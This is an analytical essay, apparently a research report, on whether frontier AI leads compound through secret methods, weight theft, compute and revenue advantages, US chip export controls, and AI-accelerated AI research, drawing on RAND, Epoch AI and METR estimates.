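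Followers may find it harder to learn which methods work at full scale than to copy the methods themselves. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. A design whose benefits grow with scale can also look unremarkable in a small test. If the leader already knows which two of ten promising ideas are worth using, a follower that hears of all ten may not have the computing power to find out.

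Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much secret methods matter by comparing companies' results after allowing for training computation and release date. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficient. But these advantages mattered mostly for small models. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90% of performance. Its share rose from 77% for the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, to 88% for GPT-4.5. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between models near the top and bottom of the range.

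Microsoft's lead in efficiency shows why "secret" is too strong a word for these differences. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on synthetic data, and the study counts good datasets and teacher models as part of a company's advantage, so much of Microsoft's lead may come from practices that other companies know about and could copy.

The study can't rule out temporary advantages from secret methods. It gives each company a single level of efficiency for the whole period, so a method that helped one company for six months and then spread would not show up as a company advantage. The data also end in March 2025, before much of the progress in reinforcement learning. A leader can still stay ahead through secrecy if it keeps finding new methods as the old ones spread, but no single method has yet kept followers behind for much more than a year.

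## Can theft of models or methods erase a lead?

A company's secrets usually spread over months, as researchers publish, change jobs or rediscover each other's ideas, but a thief can get them all at once. Stolen weights are a finished model that anyone with suitable chips can run. Stolen research methods, training code or chip designs only help to build later models, for which the thief still needs computing power, data and staff.

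### A finished model in a file

Weights are an unusual target because they cost a great deal to produce and very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival that steals a model's weights can run it without the computation, training data and algorithmic improvements needed to reproduce it. The rival needs only computing power and the model's architecture, or basic design, which it may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million dollars pays for at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words.

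The weights of even the largest models fit on a hard drive. Kimi K3's take up about 1.4 terabytes. SecurityWeek points out that a theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original.

Still, weights are easier to guard than methods. Copying terabytes of data is conspicuous, and most employees can use a model through an interface, without access to the weights themselves. But many people need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can remember it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), adds that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some methods away.

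RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral AI in early 2024. Neither was the best model in the world, so these leaks don't show what happens when the leader loses its weights.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The US prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, over information about chips and data-centre software, not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

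During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's designs to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. In August, the judge found this evidence insufficient and threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts, according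 to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; its investor, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*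 (2026).

The case proves that one employee could take valuable secrets from a very well-resourced company for about a year, but not that the theft helped China catch up. None of the leading Chinese models came from Ding's company, and designs for chips and data centres are of little use until someone builds them.

### How long the effect lasts

Suppose a follower is six months behind, both sides improve by 14 points a year, and the follower steals the leader's best weights. Its lag falls to zero that day. But the leader keeps improving, and the follower has no more chips or researchers than before to build a successor. Two months later, the follower is two months behind. After six months, its own research reaches the level of the stolen model, as it would have without the theft, and the lag is back to six months.

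The table compares this with a follower that steals the newest weights every three months. All lags are in months.

| Months after first theft | Lag without theft | Lag after a single theft | Lag with a theft every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Stealing once has no lasting effect because it doesn't change the causes of the thief's lag, such as having less computing power. If the thief steals repeatedly, it stays only a month and a half behind on average for as long as the thefts continue.

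The thief might do somewhat better than this by fine-tuning the stolen model well, which could put it slightly ahead of the leader for a while. It could also steal a model that the leader had not yet released. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, so someone who stole it then would have been ahead of the public frontier.

Stolen weights can also help to train the follower's next models. American companies close accounts to stop distillation, but a follower that had the weights could generate as much training data from them as its chips allowed. If this added 3 points to the follower's own models, the lag would level off at about three and a half months instead of six. The lag would grow again once the stolen model was too old to improve the follower's models.

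The number of chips a thief has also limits what it can do with the weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3, so a stolen model would not have let it take over the leader's customers. An intelligence agency that wants a model only for its own hackers needs far fewer chips.

Even a brief loss of the lead in a dangerous capability can do lasting harm. The defenders who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 had up to seven months to repair software before anyone could download the weights of a model with similar skills. If there had been a theft in April, they could have lost that time permanently, even if the lead was later restored.

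Stolen methods would usually shorten the lag by less than stolen models would. In the earlier example, where effective compute grows twelvefold a year, learning the leader's methods six months late added 2.7 months to a follower's lag. A spy who passed on every method immediately would remove those 2.7 months. A single theft would help only with models the follower began in the next six months, because after that it would have learned the stolen methods anyway.

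Stealing a breakthrough helps a follower more than stealing an ordinary method. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. A follower that had stolen OpenAI's method well before the launch might have matched o1-preview almost at once.

Chip and data-centre secrets work more slowly, by increasing the follower's computing power. In the same example, if the secrets let a follower get 20% more computation out of its chips, they would shorten its lag by

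ln 1.2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.07 years

or a little under a month. This gain would last as long as the 20% advantage did, but it would begin only after the follower had put the designs into use.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

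An average technology company with only common protections is at level 1. Ding's theft falls under level 3, because he was an insider. Level 5 is especially hard to reach for a company that sells access to its models, because a model that customers can use online at any hour is hard to isolate.

To set the levels, the experts rated how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each class of attacker. They agreed that insiders were a serious risk and largely agreed about the weaker attackers, but they agreed much less about states. RAND warns that its ratings for states may be too low, because states can reuse tools they have already paid for and may have methods that outside experts don't know about. It notes that hackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

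The ratings estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, so an attacker who tries repeatedly has better odds. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

In 2024, RAND judged that if AI advanced quickly, adequate protection against theft would require far more investment than companies seemed on course to make. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a company's security has improved since then, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. Published commitments can be vague. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it. Such a rule excludes most employees, but it would not stop someone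 who works with the weights from stealing them.

Protecting methods against states would interfere much more with research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five matching levels for methods, based on compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only the parts of the work they need. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years of preparation and need government help.

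Such restrictions could shrink the lead they are meant to protect. If they slowed the leader's research by 10%, the leader would lose 1.2 months of progress every year. Stopping a spy who passed on every method would restore only 2.7 months of the lead, and would do so only once. If the follower kept its own pace, then after a little over two years the lead would be smaller with the restrictions than without them. A company might still accept slower research to protect a method that would make dangerous capabilities easier to build, or a breakthrough that it expected to keep secret for a long time.

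### Would anyone notice?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months since early 2025. The lag would have been a few weeks if a Chinese developer had been continuously stealing the best American weights and releasing them as its own. Most of the leading Chinese companies also publish their weights, so an American company could recognise a direct copy of its model. Kimi K3 does not appear to be a copy of one of the strongest American models, because it did far worse than they did in the British and American hacking tests.

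Maintaining continuous access would also be hard. Stealing once every three months for two years would take eight thefts. If each had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all eight would succeed only 17% of the time. An intruder who stayed inside the network undetected would have far better odds, though, and RAND writes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

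The measured lag can't rule out concealed theft. A developer could use stolen weights only to produce training data, which would shorten its lag but not eliminate it. The observed lags are shorter than the 11 months in the earlier standard example, but distillation and the quick spread of methods could explain that without theft.

Criminal cases are a poor guide to how much theft there is. The public learned of Ding's thefts only when prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began, and his methods were crude. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The persistent lag is therefore better evidence about companies, which release their best models to earn money, than about intelligence agencies, which could secretly use a stolen model for years.

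## Do computing power and money make a lead grow?

A thief that steals a model only once falls behind again because it still has fewer chips than the leader. If a lead also brings in money and chips, catching up becomes harder for every follower. Better models would earn more revenue, which would buy more chips to train still better models. A company slightly ahead could then pull away even from rivals with equal talent and methods.

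A large advantage in computing power is not enough to make a lead grow. If the leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower, the lag formula given earlier implies that the lag stays the same length. For the lead to compound, it has to cause that ratio to grow.

### How large is the resource gap?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time and was less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. Neither the 10% nor the 5% includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

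| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power by location, since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 7 |
| AI infrastructure investment, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| Annualised revenue of leading developers, 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | $10.7 billion (seven companies) | 10 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

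The investment figures for 2026 come from *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September report by the American research firm Rhodium Group that also compares revenues. The private investment figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index. They leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own earnings, as well as state funds, which matter more in China.

凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Rhodium's findings, puts the state's share of direct investment in Chinese AI at about 25% in 2026. In chips and servers, state investors supply 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. If the state also provided a quarter of the money in 2025, adding that money to China's total would narrow the 23-fold gap only to about 17-fold.

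The Chinese start-ups Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025.

### Do better models earn more?

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The largest Chinese figures were about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba and $1.8 billion for Z.ai. Moonshot had $1 billion and DeepSeek $500 million. The two American figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

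A lead of about half a year has therefore coincided with ten times the revenue. Higher prices explain part of the revenue difference. Anthropic's most expensive models cost about $2 to $4 for a standard task, while most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

Another reason, which has little to do with capability, is that anyone can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, usually without paying the developer. An Epoch AI study that 张 summarises in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* tracked GLM 5.3 Flash after Z.ai released it on 26 August. Within a day, 12 other companies were offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter. Twenty days after the release, 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic had fallen from 88% to 22%. The study also estimates that DeepSeek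 receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Developers could change this through their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue, and Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what the large American cloud companies earn from the model. It's uncertain whether a court would enforce such a licence, because the copyright status of model weights is unsettled.

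Followers' revenue can also grow quickly. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, though such growth is easier from a small base. Improving a model seems to raise revenue for followers as well as leaders.

### Does the revenue buy the chips?

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The cloud companies that build data centres also have less cash to spare. Rhodium Group reports that free cash flow (the cash left after investment) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They borrowed $163 billion in those six months.

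Investors and lenders are therefore paying for much of the expansion in the hope of future revenue. A lead helps a company attract this money, but investors also bet on followers. In Rhodium's comparison, DeepSeek's valuation was 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot's 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. The Chinese companies' higher multiples only partly make up for their smaller size. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth about $1.4 trillion, so either could raise about $14 billion by selling 1% of itself, which is more than the seven Chinese developers earn in a year.

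China's large technology companies have less room to spend. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the April-to-June quarter, Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% while its profit fell 75%, and it later raised $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Companies with money also can't always buy chips. Tencent's capital spending fell gradually during 2025 because it struggled to get them.

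Even so, the 2026 investment figures don't show the gap between the countries growing. The United States is spending about six times as much as China, slightly less than its sevenfold advantage in existing computing power. If a dollar bought as much compute in both countries, a year of this spending would barely change the ratio. But a dollar probably buys less in China, where companies can't freely purchase the best chips, so the gap may still be widening a little.

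The loop is easier to see inside the United States. Epoch AI finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown. They can't keep doing so indefinitely. Frontier developers probably don't control most of the world's AI compute yet, but once they use a large share of it, their growth will depend on how fast the industry makes chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

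### Why a many-fold advantage gives a lead of only months

Yap (2026) points out in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that Chinese companies are only months behind with access to about a tenth of the funds. In a layer-by-layer comparison, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) similarly rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but tied with China in AI models. The tie is generous to China, whose models have trailed on every broad index.

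Diminishing returns explain most of the puzzle. Each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same gain in capability, so a sevenfold advantage is worth much less than it sounds. At the standard rates given earlier, a sevenfold gap gives a lag of about nine months, and each further doubling adds only a little over three months. The measured lag has been four to eight months, so the remaining difference is small.

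Serving users could account for some of it. Every chip that answers a customer's question is unavailable for training, and the leaders have far more customers. OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year just on answering people who don't pay, while DeepSeek uses over 70% of its computing power for training, according to 张. Suppose the American companies used 40% of their compute for research and training and the Chinese companies 70%. The sevenfold gap would then be only fourfold where it affects new models:

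7 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4

The expected lag falls from about nine months to under seven, though the 40% figure is an assumption. Serving customers also brings in money for later chips, so this effect slows compounding rather than preventing it.

Chinese companies also train models in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data track who owns chips, not who uses them. If renting abroad gave Chinese companies 50% more computing power than they have at home, the expected lag would fall by another two months, to a little under five. Distillation, which was earlier estimated to shorten the lag by perhaps one to four months, would then reduce it to between one and four months.

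That is less than the lag researchers measure, so the explanations together predict that followers catch up faster than they do. Either at least one explanation is weaker than these figures assume, or followers lose time in other ways, such as waiting to learn new methods. Public data can't show which of these is true.

Comparing countries also hides how companies divide the compute. The best American developer can't use every chip in the United States. A large stock of chips gives a company a lead only if it uses them well for training. Amazon is one of the five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it rents many of its chips to others, including Anthropic, and its Ergo model is almost six months behind the frontier.

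### How US chip controls work

The United States uses export controls to try to widen the gap in computing power directly. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and resale from one foreign country to another.

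BIS rates chips partly by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800.

Smugglers have got around the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the standard rates, losing it would have lengthened the Chinese lag by about two months. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years,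 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

US policy then changed several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By 2026, Chinese companies could more easily get Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and Rhodium reports shipments from August.

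China's own government then became an obstacle. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the stockpile equaled almost a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

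Chinese companies could also legally get around controls on shipments by renting the same chips in another country. BIS (2026) said the purpose of a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was to close this route.

The rule works through the chips and not through the rental contract, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined rating of 12 million, which is about

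12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a little over a third of the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between small sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now requires a licence, though American companies operating there are exempt.

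The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. A follower's lag grows between releases, so releasing every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China's lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released strong models between Moonshot's.

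This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. BIS could grant licences, Moonshot could rent amounts below the threshold, and Beijing could release the H200s in Hong Kong. A company hoping for looser rules or more state support also has a reason to describe the damage as severe.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the export controls push China to make the chips it can't buy. Their best example is LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the controls began. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has also supplied more chips in 2026. Shortages of Nvidia chips and Beijing's limits on H200 imports both give Chinese manufacturers eager customers.

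LongCat shows that Chinese chips are good enough to train a large model, but making enough of them is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory chips. Huawei's output could still grow even if its share fell from 4% to 1%. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the market, Huawei's would grow by more than half over those two years.

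The difference in scale is similar for individual sites and shipments. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, roughly the total that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for all of China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and concluded that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

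China's position could improve over a longer period. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of global AI compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. This doesn't directly contradict the forecast for Huawei, since China can also import chips, and measuring by power overstates the share of a country with less efficient chips. China has plenty of electricity to run them, and TIME describes energy as its advantage and chips as its bottleneck.

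The controls can therefore speed up China's chip industry and still leave its AI companies short of compute for years. The case for accepting that tradeoff depends partly on whether leads compound. If they do, a few years of scarcity could put Chinese companies permanently behind. Otherwise, the controls give the United States a somewhat longer lead until Chinese production catches up.

### What would compounding look like?

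The clearest sign that computing power makes a lead grow would be a lag, measured in months, that grows as the gap in computing power grows. The effect would be delayed because a developer has to install new chips, run experiments, train a model and test it. Chips bought today might affect released models in six months to a year.

China's share of the world's AI compute was already falling before the end of 2025, and the effect should have begun to show in its models from the middle of 2026. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in October was well within the usual range. The jump in the American frontier in November fits better with the idea that leads compound, but that jump came from a single model.

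A modest effect would be hard to detect. If the compute gap grew by a third in a year, the lag would grow by only about 1.4 months at the standard rates, which is within the normal variation between releases. If the gap doubled, the lag would grow by more than three months, which should be visible over several releases. If the lag still did not grow, something else would have to be offsetting the leader's extra computing power.

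The remote-access rule complicates this test. If the rule lengthens the Chinese lag in 2027, that will show that computing power matters, but not that a lead grows by itself, since a government will have widened the gap. Comparing Chinese companies would help to separate the rule's effect from that of a lead that grows by itself. Losing overseas data centres should hurt developers that rent there much more than those that train on chips in China, whereas faster American progress paid for by American revenue would leave all of them further behind.

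## Does using AI to do AI research make a lead grow?

A developer takes many months to turn revenue into chips, and months more to turn chips into a better model. AI models that do research could make this cycle much faster. If a developer's best model writes code, runs experiments and suggests new methods, the developer finishes its next model sooner, and that model is an even better researcher. This is called recursive self-improvement. A developer only slightly ahead might then improve faster than its rivals until none of them could catch up.

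Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues against runaway leads on the grounds that each further increase in computation brings a smaller gain, so models built on small budgets should get closer and closer to the best ones. But that analysis covers scaling up models in the current way and doesn't address what happens once models speed up the research. Epoch AI calls a runaway loop in AI software plausible but uncertain.

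### Strong feedback, constant lag

Let C be a developer's capability, and suppose that its speed of progress depends only on the capability it already has:

dC/dt = f(C)

If the rate of progress depends on capability in the same way for the leader and the follower, the follower improves as fast at each level as the leader did at that level. A follower that starts seven months behind therefore stays seven months behind, however strong the feedback from using AI to do AI research.

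Take dC/dt = C², where doubling a developer's capability makes its progress four times as fast. The solution is

C = 1/(T − t)

where t is the time in months and T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. No real system gets there, but the formula shows what happens on the way. If T is 24 for the leader and 31 for the follower, the ratio of their capabilities is (31 − t)/(24 − t). The table sets the leader's starting capability to 1.

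| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 7 months |
| 12 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 18 | 4 | 1.85 | 2.2 | 7 months |
| 23 | 24 | 3 | 8 | 7 months |

The leader starts 30% more capable than the follower and ends up eight times as capable, even though its lead in time does not grow. If scores on a capability index rise with the logarithm of capability, the score gap also grows about eightfold.

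Feedback therefore makes each month of a lead more valuable, so a constant lag can still be decisive. At month 23, the follower needs only seven more months to reach the leader's level, but the leader may be able to do a great deal in that time with a system eight times as capable.

### When the lag itself changes

The lag grows if the leader follows a faster law, for example because it has more computing power or research models that nobody else can get. Suppose that at month 0 the leader's progress becomes 20% faster at every level of capability. Its T moves from month 24 to month 20, while the follower's stays at month 31, so the final lag is 11 months instead of seven. The backward-looking lag again grows slowly, staying at seven months until month 7 and reaching only 7.8 months by month 12.

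Spillovers shrink the lag. If the follower improves 20% faster at every level than the leader did, because it copies the leader's methods, the lag shrinks by a fifth of a month every month. It falls to 4.6 months by month 12 and to less than two by the end. In reality, this effect would probably fade as the follower drew close and had less to copy.

Whether a lead compounds thus depends on how much of the extra research speed the leader can keep to itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two competing blocs to examine this question. In the model, absent other influences, the technology gap changes at a rate of λ times its size per year. λ ranges from −0.30, which halves the gap in 2.3 years, to 0.50, which doubles it in 1.4 years.

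The upper value comes from a short calculation. Software progress runs at about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, and automated research makes it four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that only the leader has automated its research, that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can:

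0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Nobody has measured that quarter. If rivals could copy everything, this term would be zero. Accordingly, early leads fade in some of Sytsma's simulations, while in others even modest leads become extreme. In the model, followers that respond while the gap is small do much better than those that wait, but most interventions have little effect once a research loop of this kind is established.

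Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same kind of hyperbolic growth to whole economies. It concludes that a leading country could outgrow everyone else, but probably only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. That would be hard, because companies in the leading country compete to sell their technology abroad.

### From more code to faster progress

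The most impressive figures on AI-assisted research are about code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026). But writing code is only part of research, and progress also comes from sources other than research.

Kwa (2026), in a note for the evaluation group METR, starts from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives

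8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher would get 2.8 times as much done. Other assumptions give 2.3 to 2.9. Others at METR disagree with the approach, and the eightfold figure may flatter AI, because models often write longer code than people do and produce some that is barely worth having. If half of the extra code is padding, the same formula gives a factor of two.

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computation for experiments matter about equally, in which case better methods arrive faster only by the square root of the increase in work. Better methods are in turn only one part of progress, since models also improve because companies train them with more computation. If each accounts for half, the steps look like this:

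| Step | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8× | – |
| Researchers' work | 2.8× | 12× |
| Discovery of better methods | 1.7× | 3.5× |
| Overall progress | 1.3× | 2.2× |

An eightfold increase in code thus becomes a 1.3-fold increase in progress. The autumn column starts from an informal estimate by Anthropic's staff, who told Cotra's colleagues that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The calculation also leaves out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra thinks it would take roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' work to keep overall progress at double speed.

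Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey revealed little, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's controlled experiment in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up found speed-ups of 4% to 20%, probably an underestimate because programmers who relied on AI were reluctant to work without it. These experiments used much weaker models than those of late 2026 and studied work on existing open-source software, not on developing frontier models.

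### One company at double speed

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

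The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

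METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the redactions are a small example of a leader limiting spillovers.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. By early November, Anthropic was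 warning investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought that July's models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

From METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number:

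2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

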